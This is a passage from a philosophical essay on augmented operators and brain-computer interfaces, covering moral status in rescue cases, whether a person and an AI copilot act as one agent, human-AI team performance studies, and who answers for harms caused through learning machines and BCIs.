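Suppose a fire has left two people unconscious at opposite ends of the hall, and a firefighter has time to reach only one. One is a clerk with no devices. The other is the augmented operator from case 5, whose implants have made her much more intelligent than the clerk. Either would live another 40 years if rescued.

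If Buchanan is right, the operator's intelligence gives her no stronger claim to rescue, and the firefighter may go to whoever is nearer or toss a coin. The firefighter should probably still save her first if she were the only person who could close a valve before gas reached the town, though for the townspeople's sake. The clerk would have the same priority if he had the only key. Augmentation can also weaken someone's claim to help. If the operator were wearing a powered suit that could walk her to the exit, the firefighter should go to the clerk, who has no other way out.

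Now suppose that her artificial parts would let her live for another 400 years. Schwitzgebel and Garza give a similar example, in which a woman of eighty has ten years left and her artificial twin has a thousand. They think it is arguably a greater tragedy if the twin dies. We can see what this implies by treating the strength of a person's claim as a product:

claim = w × b

Here w is the weight a person's status gives her interests, and b is what she stands to lose, measured crudely in years of good life. If the clerk and the operator have equal status, w is 1 for both. The clerk's claim is then 1 × 40 = 40 and the operator's is 1 × 400 = 400. The operator's claim would outweigh the combined claims of nine clerks, which add up to 360.

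Higher status would instead raise w. If w were 2 for the operator and she had only 40 years left, her claim would be 80 against the clerk's 40. If she had 20 years left, their claims would be equal. So someone who thinks that the firefighter should save the operator may believe that she has a higher status, or only that she has more to lose. Bostrom and Yudkowsky make the same point about saving a human being rather than a bird. It makes little difference to the clerk whether the operator has a higher status or more to lose, so the equal status that DeGrazia prefers would protect the clerk less than he might hope.

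Many people will reject the multiplication. They may think the firefighter should give a woman of thirty and a man of seventy an equal chance of rescue, even though she has more years ahead of her. If they are right, 400 years should not give the operator priority either. But that is a claim about fairness that doesn't follow from equal status alone.

Speed of thought causes a similar problem. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest, without arguing for it, that when the length of an experience matters, we should count how long it lasts for the person who has it. An implant could hardly make living tissue run a thousand times faster, but a wholly artificial colleague might think that fast. A minute of pain on the clock would then last nearly 17 hours for him. If he and the clerk were in equally intense pain, the extra length would be a strong reason to help him first, even if being artificial gave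 his pain no extra weight.

Even if the operator has a stronger claim to be rescued first, it doesn't follow that the firefighter may push the clerk into the fire to clear the way. Agar worries that higher status would eventually justify killing as well.

### Borrowed abilities

So far the greater capacities have been the operator's own, but in case 3 much of the skill belongs to a program that she can disconnect. Suppose a later version also supplies intelligence, so that while it is running she understands arguments that nobody else can follow. If this understanding gave her a higher status, she would lose that status whenever she switched the program off, and the firefighter would need to know whether it was running.

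If the program only gives an operator conclusions to repeat, the abilities are not hers, just as someone who reads out a brilliant lawyer's advice has not become a brilliant lawyer. But she may be able to explain each step of the program's reasoning while connected, find mistakes in it and apply it to a new case. Clark and Chalmers's argument then gives some reason to count the program as part of how she thinks, and it is less clear that she is only borrowing its abilities.

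Whether she loses status at six o'clock also depends on how status relates to time. Schwitzgebel and Garza allow that status may depend on what a being was, will be or would have been able to do, as well as on what it can do now. We need something like this to explain why people do not stop being persons when they fall asleep, and it also helps with devices that restore an ability. Suppose a brain injury leaves a man unable to follow a conversation or make a plan, and an implant restores these abilities. A technician who switches the implant off for an hour to change a part owes him what she would owe a patient under anaesthetic.

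The same reasoning counts against the idea that a detachable program could confer a higher status. If the woman keeps that status in the evening because she would understand the arguments with the program on, her unaided colleague can say that he would too if someone lent him the program. Her having used it before is a poor reason to rank her above him, and her owning the licence is a worse one. So the program either gives her no higher status or gives it to everyone who could use it. Buchanan avoids this puzzle because both were persons before the program existed. Agar's question remains open for permanent changes like those in case 5, where there may be nothing to switch off or lend.

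If the program itself could feel or want things, switching it off might wrong the program. There would then be two beings whose interests counted, rather than one being who counted twice as much.

### Status as a matter of relationships

All these arguments require some knowledge of what a being can feel and understand. The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel object that we can't verify this. Nobody can observe another being's pain directly, and philosophers don't agree on which capacities matter. On their relational view, a being's moral status arises from how we live with it and is not an inner property that we first discover and then respond to. People name their dogs and grieve for them but eat pigs, and hardly any have compared the two animals' minds. Gunkel draws on Emmanuel Levinas, for whom another's face makes a demand on us before we know what kind of being we have met.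 Schwitzgebel (2023) discusses an objection in Gunkel's book *Person, Thing, Robot* to the no-relevant-difference argument.

The relational view describes well how people at the waste store treat each other. The woman's colleagues have eaten lunch with her for twenty years, and none of them would ask for a brain scan after her operation before treating her as a colleague again. The view could also explain why they might come to treat an artificial colleague as one of them, even if they haven't settled what goes on inside him.

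But relationships can be unjust, as they were between slaveholders and the people they enslaved, who often lived closely together. If the woman's colleagues were disgusted by her implants and stopped speaking to her, a simple version of the relational view would imply that her status had fallen. Affection can also mislead people. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a stranger and ASIMO, a small Honda robot with big dark eyes, falling overboard. The robot cries for help so convincingly that a passenger saves it while the stranger drowns.

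Coeckelbergh and Gunkel can still criticise existing relationships when people shut others out, and ask people to be more open to unfamiliar beings. But they then need to explain why the colleagues wronged the woman by ignoring her and would not have wronged a forklift. The obvious explanation is that she minded being ignored. Schwitzgebel and Garza can accept part of the relational view, since they allow that social relationships affect moral status directly, but relationships don't seem able to replace capacities.

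The complaint about verification is harder to answer. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma*, expects that we may soon have AI systems that might be persons or might fall far short of personhood. Giving them full rights could sacrifice real human interests for things that have no interests worth the sacrifice, while refusing could do them terrible wrongs. This is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't show that capacities are irrelevant. An anaesthetist who can't tell whether a patient feels pain has a reason to be careful because the pain would matter.

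We know more about the woman in case 5 than about a new machine, because she certainly had experiences before her first operation. She can also tell her doctors whether anything has changed, but this evidence is imperfect, because a device that reproduced all the effects of the old tissue would also reproduce her reassuring answers. Schwitzgebel and Garza advise designers to avoid making artificial intelligences whose status is unclear. A manufacturer can follow this advice by not building the machine, but a surgeon cannot follow it so easily, because her patient already exists and may die without the next part. If the hospital treats the woman as a person and is wrong about what she can feel, it loses some time and money, whereas if it mistakenly treats her as equipment, its technicians may hurt her every time they adjust a part.

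## Whether operator and machine act as one agent

An agent has aims and acts on its beliefs about how to achieve them. The woman in the waste store is an agent, whatever equipment she uses. It is less clear whether she and a machine can form a single agent. Those who believe this is possible often expect the two to become more closely integrated as the machine improves, but a better machine might also leave her with less to do.

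### Symbiosis as an interim stage

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960), an American psychologist who became an important figure in early computing, expected both of these things to happen, one after the other. He began with two arrangements that he did not regard as partnerships. In the "mechanically extended man", a phrase he took from North, the operator supplies the initiative, the direction and the standard of success, while the machinery extends his arm or eye. The remote arm in case 1 is an example. In a "humanly extended machine", engineers tried to automate everything, and the people who remain mostly do the jobs that nobody could automate. The woman does such a job for a few seconds when she reads a scorched label for one of the forty machines.

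Licklider hoped for something different from either, which he called symbiosis. His model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect's larva feeds inside the fig. In his version, people would set goals, suggest hypotheses and judge results, and computers would do the routine work in between. He had kept a record of his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six sets of experimental results into a comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to see what they meant. He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate.

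The tree and the insect are still two organisms, however much they depend on each other. Licklider's symbiosis is therefore a close partnership between two parties, and he did not need to claim that they become one agent.

He also did not expect the symbiosis to last, and conceded that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most kinds of thinking. A study group had estimated that machines alone could not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. He wrote that this left about five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though the 15 might turn out to be 10 or 500. He thought people would set the goals "at least in the early years". On this account, better machines first bring operator and computer closer together and later make the operator unnecessary.

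Licklider also foresaw that the contributions of operator and computer would sometimes blend so completely that they would be hard to separate. If both find the same precedent and the computer recommends the action the operator favours, it is hard to say which of them made the decision.

### An AI copilot for a brain cap

Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) have built a system close to case 3 that needs no surgery. *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with three uninjured people and a man whose spinal cord injury had paralysed his legs. Each wore a cap that picks up the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. These signals are much noisier than those from an implant, so the decoder had to tell only four actions apart. The paralysed man tried to move his left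 leg, his right leg or both legs, or kept still, and the decoder turned these into movements left, right, up and down.

In one task, participants moved a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets and held it there for half a second. An AI copilot received the decoded movements and the cursor's positions. It calculated how likely the participant was to want each target, and pulled the cursor towards the targets in proportion to those probabilities. In the other task, participants steered a robotic arm over a table with four blocks and four crosses. A camera and object-recognition software located them. The arm automatically picked up or put down a block whenever it came within 2.54 centimetres of an available block or cross.

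With the copilot, the paralysed man reached targets 3.9 times as fast and the others 2.1 times as fast, according to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review that gives the published results. The earlier preprint gave slightly higher figures. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), the engineering school's own account, adds that the paralysed man moved all four blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not complete the task without it.

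A simpler version of the arm task, in which participants had to put a specified block on a specified cross, shows more clearly how much of the gain came from the machine. The supplement to the published paper, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), reports that the paralysed man succeeded in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and 10 of 32 with it. The three uninjured participants together succeeded in 25 of 80 attempts without it and 63 of 80 with it.

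In one sense the machine produced the whole gain, since the same man wore the same cap in both conditions. But the machine had no information about which block he was supposed to move. If it had chosen a block and a cross at random, it would have found the right pair once in 16 attempts, or about twice in 32. The man had no successes alone, but together they had ten. Those ten can't be divided into his share and the machine's, because they depended on both.

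The cursor results can at least be divided into stages. In the preprint, Lee and colleagues found no significant difference, with or without the copilot, in how long participants took to first touch the target. Settling on the target then took a median of 4.74 seconds without the copilot and 0.05 seconds with it. The program influenced the cursor throughout, but it seems to have contributed most near the target.

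These results come from very few people. In *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who was not involved in the study, told Science Media Centre Spain that it had only one patient and no control group, and that its tasks were not designed to resemble daily life. The team also tested two other people with paraplegia for a day, but stopped because the decoder could not read their attempted leg movements well. None of the four main participants had lost the use of their hands, so they were not yet augmented operators and could presumably have moved the blocks faster without any equipment.

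### Success without control

Fernández's claim that the copilot helps without taking control away from the user is true only as long as the copilot infers the right goal. Lee and colleagues point out that if the cursor copilot had inferred the wrong target, the participant would never have reached the right one. In some early trials, where the arm used a more complicated rule to choose between blocks, it once picked up the wrong block and twice failed to put a block down on a cross that the participant had reached.

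A copilot can even make an operator more successful while leaving her with less control. Suppose the program in case 3 knows from the work schedule that the woman wants drum 7 on 95 per cent of occasions and drum 8 on the other 5 per cent. Her implant indicates the correct drum 80 per cent of the time. One morning it indicates drum 8. The probability that she really wants drum 8 is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 0.17.

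So the program sends the arm to drum 7 every time, because drum 7 is still more likely even when the implant signals drum 8. This means she has no influence over which drum the arm fetches. Over 100 reaches the program gets 95 right, whereas following the implant alone would get about 80 right. But on the five occasions when she wants drum 8, the program gets none right, whereas the implant alone would have got about four.

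Licklider thought dealing with very unlikely situations was one of the operator's most important functions, and this program removes it. The problem could not arise in the same way in the arm experiments, because the researchers assigned blocks and crosses at random, so the program had no schedule to guess from. A copilot in a user's kitchen would have plenty of context, such as the time of day and what she usually drinks. As copilots get better at using context, their designers will have to decide how much weight to give a person's wishes when they are unusual.

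### The feeling of being in control

The woman might not notice that she had lost control, because the arm goes where she wants in 95 reaches out of 100. Psychologists call the feeling of producing a movement and its effects the "sense of agency." Several experiments with BCIs give reasons to be careful about treating this feeling as good evidence that a person and a device act as one.

In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) asked 15 healthy people to move a cursor left or right by imagining clasping their left or right hand. The researchers sometimes delayed the cursor by up to 3.75 seconds, sometimes moved it opposite to the decoded signal, and sometimes moved it at random. After each trial, participants answered yes or no to whether they had felt in control of the cursor.

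Participants usually felt less in control when the cursor's movement didn't match their decoded brain activity. But when they were controlling the cursor badly and the mismatch happened to correct their errors, they could feel strongly in control, and a larger mismatch could strengthen the feeling. Suppose someone imagines clasping her left hand to move the cursor left, but the decoder mostly reads "right". If the experimenters reverse the cursor, it goes left as she intended, and she feels that she moved it, even though it did the opposite of what the decoder read.

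People can feel a sense of agency even when they have no control. Bashford and Mehring (2016), in *Ownership and Agency of an Independent Supernumerary Hand*, led people to believe they were moving an extra virtual hand through a BCI. Their brain activity had no effect on the hand, but seeing it make the correct movement 80 per cent of the time was enough to make them feel agency over it. *Mine Works Better* describes other experiments in which flattering feedback had a similar effect. In one of them, the feedback helped people who had been bad at producing the right brain activity, but people who had been good at it got worse.

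An experiment on ordinary hand movements shows how a copilot might strengthen an operator's sense of agency while taking over part of the work. In *Modified sensory feedback enhances the sense of agency during continuous body movements*, Aoyagi, Wen and colleagues (2021) disturbed people's control of a virtual object with a delay or a wrist weight. Participants' sense of agency increased when the object was displayed halfway between where their hand was and where it should have been. This position is the weighted average used in shared control, with equal weight given to the hand and the target.

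A likely explanation is that people judge whether they caused something partly by comparing what they expected with what they see. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* suggests that the feeling of agency over a robot similarly depends on whether the robot does what its user predicts. This comparison is normally a sensible test, because a person's movements match her intentions mainly when her intentions cause them. But a copilot that aims at the same target as the user can produce the match by itself. Someone who presses the button at a pedestrian crossing may likewise feel that she stopped the traffic, even if the lights run on a timer and the button isn't connected.

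The feeling of control is sometimes accurate. Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, found that people felt more control over a robotic hand when the system decoded their brain activity better. This fits the other results, because nobody was secretly correcting the hand. The feeling is therefore better evidence of control in a plain BCI than in one with a good copilot.

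People can also be in control without feeling it. The woman in case 4 feels nothing when a drum leaves its rack on Thursday night, but it leaves because she told the forty machines to empty the hall. A more reliable test of control is to vary what the person intends and see whether the result changes with it. The UCLA team did this by choosing at random which block to tell participants to move. An inspector could do the same in case 3 by asking the woman to choose drum 8 on a few random mornings, and would soon find that she can't.

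### When combinations beat their parts

The joint performance of an operator and machine doesn't establish whether they are one agent, since two people can carry a sofa better together than either could alone and still be two agents. Performance does help show whether there is a reason to keep the operator, and Licklider expected that to change.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed the 106 experiments on which Margondai and colleagues partly relied. Each experiment measured a person alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better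 alone (g = −0.23). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the combination would score about 2.3 points below its better member.

The average combines two opposite effects. The combination beat both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one research team show this clearly, since the AI's accuracy and the screen layout were the same in both.

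| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at telling when to trust it. Someone who is right about only 55 per cent of reviews has little basis for knowing which of the AI's answers to reject. Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses when people chose between fixed options, but a small average gain when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain might have been due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task probably was not.

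Most of those AI systems are now out of date. In *AutoAnalysis*, published in October 2026, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone) analyzed 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new, and found much the same pattern. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure depends on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

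In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This finding is exploratory, and the 2024 analysis included only three experiments of that kind, but it would explain the contrast between the hotel reviews and the UCLA arm. In the hotel experiment, the person and the AI answered the same question, so the worse answer mostly added error. With the UCLA arm, the paralysed man knew which block to move and the copilot could grip it, so each contributed something different. Vaccaro and colleagues left out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone, so their average is weak evidence about arrangements like this one.

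### Chess with computer help

In chess, a person and a computer both try to find the best move, and people have watched computers get better at it for decades. In June 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated player, played a match in León, Spain, against Veselin Topalov in which each could consult a computer during the games. They drew 3–3. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. A few games can't prove much, but one would expect this result if the computers had given both men the same ability to calculate tactics and so removed part of Kasparov's advantage.

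In 2005 two American amateurs with several ordinary computers won an online chess tournament that allowed any mixture of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. They were unusually good at deciding which positions to examine and which program to consult. Many people took this as evidence that a person with a computer would always have an advantage over a computer alone.

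The edge did not last in ordinary play. Chess programs are now so strong that a person who overrules one is much more likely to spoil its move than to improve it. People still guide programs in correspondence chess, where a player may have days to choose a move, but so many top-level games end in draws that it is hard to tell how much the guidance helps. Licklider's interim stage seems to have lasted perhaps 15 or 20 years in chess.

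The rules of chess fix the aim of the game, so a program never needs a person to give it one. But in the waste store, somebody has to decide whether the hall should be empty by Friday. Better machines can make the woman's skill at moving drums worthless without making that decision for her.

### Supervised AI research

AI laboratories now use their own systems in their research, in an arrangement much like case 4. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work. Anthropic reported these figures itself and used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led.

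OpenAI said in the same month that it had, by its own measurements, an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security, a news site, reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

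A count of interventions cannot show which way the work is moving, because it doesn't record why those people stepped in. A researcher who stepped in because the agent was stuck on something nobody had managed to automate was extending the machine, as the woman does when she reads the scorched label, while one who stepped in because the results made her want to investigate something else was directing it. In either case, the laboratories describe something more like a manager and her staff than a single researcher with a larger brain.

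### One agent, a user or a group

An operator and a machine that work closely together can be described as one extended agent, as the parity principle would suggest if it covered acting as well as thinking. They can also be described as a user and her tool, in which case only the user acts, however much the tool contributes.

The third comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that a group can be an agent in addition to its members. They count a group as an agent if it has things that work like beliefs and aims and acts on them fairly consistently. A company can qualify, but a crowd waiting for a train does not. Unlike the parts of an extended agent, the members of a group can remain agents themselves.

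List and Pettit think a group can have a view of its own mainly because of a puzzle about voting. Suppose the woman, the planning program and a separate safety program decide together whether to move a drum. The rule is to move it only if the drum is sound and the aisle is clear.

| | Is the drum sound? | Is the aisle clear? | Should it be moved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planning program | Yes | No | No |
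| Safety program | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts that the drum is sound, and a majority accepts that the aisle is clear, but a majority rejects the conclusion that follows, which is that the group should move the drum. If the group decided all three questions by majority vote, it would contradict itself. It can avoid this by voting only on the first two and drawing the conclusion from the results. It will then move the drum, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. The decision belongs to the group in the sense that nobody could predict it from most members' views on moving the drum.

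The example shows that a mixed system could reach decisions in this way, but it does not show that the woman and her implant do. Two parties usually do not vote, and in case 3 they have hardly any procedure that both follow. We can tell which description fits by removing one of the parties, seeing what happens when they disagree, and finding out who can change the goal.

### Removing one of the parties

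In case 3, separating the woman from the program has the effects we would expect with a user and a tool. If the technicians disconnect the program, she still wants the drum on the trolley, and she can ask a colleague to move it or wait until the program is working again. If she goes home instead, the program can still grip any drum in the hall, but it has nothing to make it choose one.

How badly the operator and machine each perform without the other is less informative about whether they act as one agent. Fast Company reports studies in which office workers and medical staff who relied on AI became less able to do the same tasks without it. After ten years with the program, the woman might hardly be able to plan the movement of a drum on her own. She would depend on the program much more than she did at first, but the fig tree also depends on its insect, and they are still separate organisms.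 The test should therefore be whether her aims, and not only her performance, survive the separation.

In case 4, the machines keep emptying the hall while the woman is at home with flu, and she still wants it empty by Friday even if someone switches them off. She and the machines don't look much like one agent. The machines are more like a contractor she hired than a hammer she owns, because the work continues without her.

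Case 5 gives a different result. If a surgeon switches off the device that holds some of the woman's memories, she may forget which drums are leaking and that she had meant to move them first. She would then have lost part of her plan, not just a means of carrying it out. A stroke can do the same to someone with no devices, and we would say it had damaged one agent, not broken up a partnership.

### When they disagree

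A person who misremembers where she left her keys corrects her belief when she sees them on the table. She then has one belief and acts on it. A single agent made up of a person and a program should be able to settle its internal conflicts in a similar way.

If the operator steers left around a pillar and the powered suit steers right, averaging the two commands can send the suit into the pillar. The operator and suit are not acting as one agent in this case, because averaging combines their forces without settling which way to go.

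The program that chooses between drums 7 and 8 comes closer to acting as one agent with the operator. It combines her brain signals with the schedule into one estimate, much as a brain combines sight and touch. But it doesn't show her the basis for that estimate, so she can't learn that drum 7 is next on the schedule and change her mind, or explain why today is an exception. She discovers the conflict only when the arm goes to the wrong drum. If she could access that basis as quickly as her own memories, and correct it just as quickly, it would be much more natural to treat her and the program as one agent.

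A group handles disagreement through a procedure that its members accept. Suppose the program had to wait for the woman's confirmation before it went to a drum she hadn't indicated, and she had to accept a veto from the safety program. This would resemble a group, but only weakly, because the woman can disagree with the veto and still go along with it because she thinks the rule is fair, whereas the program just runs the rule. Someone who thinks the program has no views or aims of its own can describe the arrangement as a user with a well-designed tool.

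*Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that users have preferred to have more control over a robotic arm, even though a highly autonomous arm can outperform direct control by the brain. If a user and the arm were already one agent, it would be odd for the user to see the arm's share of the work as taken from them.

### Who can change the goal

With a tool, only the user can change the goal. The woman in case 3 can turn from one drum to another, and the program can't switch to moving racks on its own. In case 4 she can tell the machines to stop, but they choose their own intermediate goals, such as clearing the second aisle before the first. According to the manual, the operator who wanted drum 8 also had the right to choose it, so one has to try changing the goal to know whether it is possible.

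As the forty machines in case 4 improve, they may come to meet List and Pettit's conditions for group agency without the woman. They keep a shared record of the hall, pursue a common aim and adjust to each other's mistakes. If that is enough, the machines become an agent that works for her but does not include her. If they could also replace "empty by Friday" with some other aim and ignore her objections, she would no longer be directing them.

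The supplier of the program in case 3 could also change the goal from outside, by sending an overnight update that gives speed more weight than gentle handling. In the morning the woman would want the same drum as before, but the arm would no longer move it the way she would have chosen. Anyone who counts the woman and the program as one agent has to explain why a company can change part of that agent's goals without persuading it of anything.

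In case 5, a change that begins in the device can become the woman's own goal. Suppose the device retrieves the memory that a drum leaked last winter, and she decides to leave the drum where it is. Nobody sends her a message or persuades her, and the device doesn't have to overcome a separate wish to move the drum. Remembering something normally changes what a person wants to do in this way. A technician who put a false memory of a leak into the device could change her decision in the same way, and she would still be one agent by all three tests, even though someone else had determined what she decided.

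## Who answers for what operator and machine do together

If a robotic arm breaks a man's nose, he may want money for his treatment, and perhaps to see someone punished. Deciding whether the operator and the arm formed a single agent would not tell him who should pay or be punished. A single agent can be innocent, as when a woman acts on a false memory that a technician gave her, and two agents can share the blame for one injury, as when careless drivers collide and hit a cyclist.

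### Control and knowledge

People generally deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and knew, or should have known, that it might happen. A passenger whose arm jerks in a spasm and hits his neighbour has no control over the movement. A cook who seasons a meal with salt that a stranger has poisoned has control over what she adds, but doesn't know that the salt is poisoned. Her ignorance excuses her only if she couldn't reasonably have found out, so she would be to blame if the jar had a warning on it.

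Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, explains how these conditions normally determine who answers for a machine. The manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator can control it, and she accepts responsibility by using the machine as described. If the machine does something the manual rules out, the maker is responsible. Everyone knows the unwritten manual for candles, so a man who burns his house down with one is to blame, but if the candle explodes, he can blame the manufacturer.

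The joystick in case 1 fits this pattern. If the woman swings the arm into a colleague, she should have looked where it was going. If the arm swings by itself because of bad wiring, whoever built or maintained it is at fault. Compensation can follow other rules. In many countries a manufacturer may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care, so an order to pay doesn't prove that anyone deserved blame.

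### Machines that learn

Matthias argues that learning machines do not fit this pattern. He starts with a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars during a sandstorm, when each signal takes 20 minutes to arrive. He thinks that if the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost.

He then supposes that the vehicle can steer itself. It photographs each stretch of ground, records how hard it was to cross, and uses these records to judge similar ground later. It falls into a hole again. The technician can say she didn't command it to go there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and the decision depended on experience the vehicle gathered after it landed.

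Another of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but it could not have predicted this particular wait.

The general argument runs as follows:

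1. A person deserves blame for what a machine does only if she could control it and foresee what it would do.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules in response to places and people its designers never met, and it has to make some mistakes in order to learn.
3. Its maker and its operator therefore cannot control or foresee some of the things it does.
4. When one of these things causes harm, neither of them deserves the blame.

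Matthias adds that people often cannot supervise such machines, because the machines may be too fast for them or have information they lack. He also thinks society will not give the machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work. We must then either blame people unjustly or find a new way to deal with the harm.

People may be to blame for harm even if they couldn't predict exactly when it would happen. A dog owner who lets her dog loose in a playground, for example, only needed to foresee that a bite was likely enough to justify a lead. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, a review of the literature, reports that some ethicists extend this reasoning to brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) and hold users responsible for unintended actions, as people are for their cars, children or dogs. Others treat an unintended action as a flaw in the device. The review also cites a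 survey in which most BCI researchers agreed that users are responsible for what they do and say through the device.

Matthias anticipates part of this reply in a footnote. He allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not make their dangers clear, but he calls this a different point from responsibility for the wait itself. He is right, but responsibility of the first kind may be enough for the people who get hurt. If the manufacturer, the firm or the woman in case 4 neglected a duty, such as reporting near misses, the colleague whose leg one of the forty machines broke can blame them for that neglect, even though nobody could have predicted the turn that injured him.

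If all of them did everything they should have done, the injury was an accident, and insurance can pay for it. Matthias accepts this conclusion for the vehicle that the technician steers, and it is hard to see why learning should change it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and call the idea of a responsibility gap incoherent. They prefer to discuss control gaps, where someone or something lacks the control it morally ought to have. They understandably find the older term confusing, since "gap" suggests that somebody who ought to be blamed is missing, even when nobody did anything wrong.

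Many current AI systems also do most of their learning before they go on sale. Their makers can't predict every output, but they can test the finished version, whereas the lift in Matthias's example never stopped changing. Makers therefore have more chance to discover dangers than he assumed, and less excuse for missing them.

The remaining gap is mainly a problem of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and that the more complex the system, the harder it is to work out who was responsible. The colleague with the broken leg may be sure that someone neglected a duty but never be able to show who. This is a serious injustice, but records and inspections can reduce it because there is a responsible person to find.

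### Acting without moving

In cases 1, 2 and 4 the woman moves her body, even if only to type an instruction. In case 3 she may sit still, which is awkward for lawyers, who usually define an act as a willed bodily movement. Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues (2018) write in *Doing Things with Thoughts* that with BCIs "a motionless body, the epitome of inaction, might be acting." Before BCIs, they point out, people could affect the world only by moving, if only to speak or blink, or by failing to act when they should have.

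Under a literal reading of the usual definition of an act, a paralysed man could strangle someone with a robotic arm without committing one. A prosecutor could look for an earlier movement, such as switching on the implant that morning. But the man also switched it on on days when he harmed nobody, and a carer may have done it for him that morning.

Steinert and colleagues propose that the law should recognise only some of the events that people cause through BCIs as actions. They distinguish three kinds of device. With an active BCI, the user deliberately performs a mental task, such as imagining a hand movement. A reactive BCI detects how her brain responds to something the device presents, such as the letter she is attending to among several that flash on a screen. A passive BCI monitors her without requiring her to do anything. With the first two kinds, the user at least does something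 on purpose, but if a passive device detected that the woman was drowsy and slowed the forty machines down, it would be strange to call the slowing her act.

They also distinguish between two ways of controlling a device. In process control, the user gives a series of commands, such as "right, right, right" to turn a wheelchair. In goal selection, she picks the result and the machine works out the steps, as in case 3. This is easier for her, but gives her less say over how the arm gets there. Steinert and colleagues note that any reform has implications for freedom of thought. If imagining something can be an act, a law that prohibits certain acts may also prohibit imagining them.

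Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu (2020), in *When Thinking is Doing*, also want lawmakers to widen the definition, and think we should generally treat BCI actions like any others, though they identify some differences. Someone who catches a ball with their own hand attends to the ball, but someone using a BCI-controlled hand may have to attend to working the hand, which is more like using a net. The device is also hard to master, involuntary brain activity may trigger it, and its processing partly determines the result.

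These limits make it hard to decide how much blame a user deserves. A user with less control seems to deserve less blame. But she also knows she has less control, so using the device near other people might be reckless, much as it is reckless to take a car onto the road without having learned to drive.

Rathkopf (2024), in *Culpability, control, and brain-computer interfaces*, argues that in judging moral culpability we should treat a brain-computer interface (BCI) like an ordinary, if complex, tool. It may seem that we must first know whether the device decoded the user's intention correctly, but Rathkopf argues that this requirement is confused.

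There are good reasons to agree. Whether the device decoded a man's brain signals correctly doesn't settle whether he is guilty. It may have correctly detected that he was imagining a punch he had no intention of throwing, or it may have misread him after he had known for weeks that the arm was unreliable and kept it switched on in a crowd. As with a driver whose brakes fail, we need to know what he was trying to do, what he knew about the equipment and whether he took care. People who use BCIs seem to think of them in a similar way. The interview study *What is it like to use a BCI?* quotes one user as saying, "I can make a machine do it," and reports that users commonly see the device as a tool that could not have done the task without them.

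Calling the implant a tool doesn't solve the legal problem, though. A court that defines acts as bodily movements can count the swing of an arm as the act when someone uses a hammer, but the user of an implant makes no such movement. Rathkopf's claim about moral culpability is therefore compatible with Steinert and colleagues' case for changing the law.

### A blow from a passing thought

Suppose the woman in case 3 is arguing with a colleague standing near the robotic arm. An image of hitting him flashes through her mind. The implant misreads it as a command, and the arm breaks his nose.

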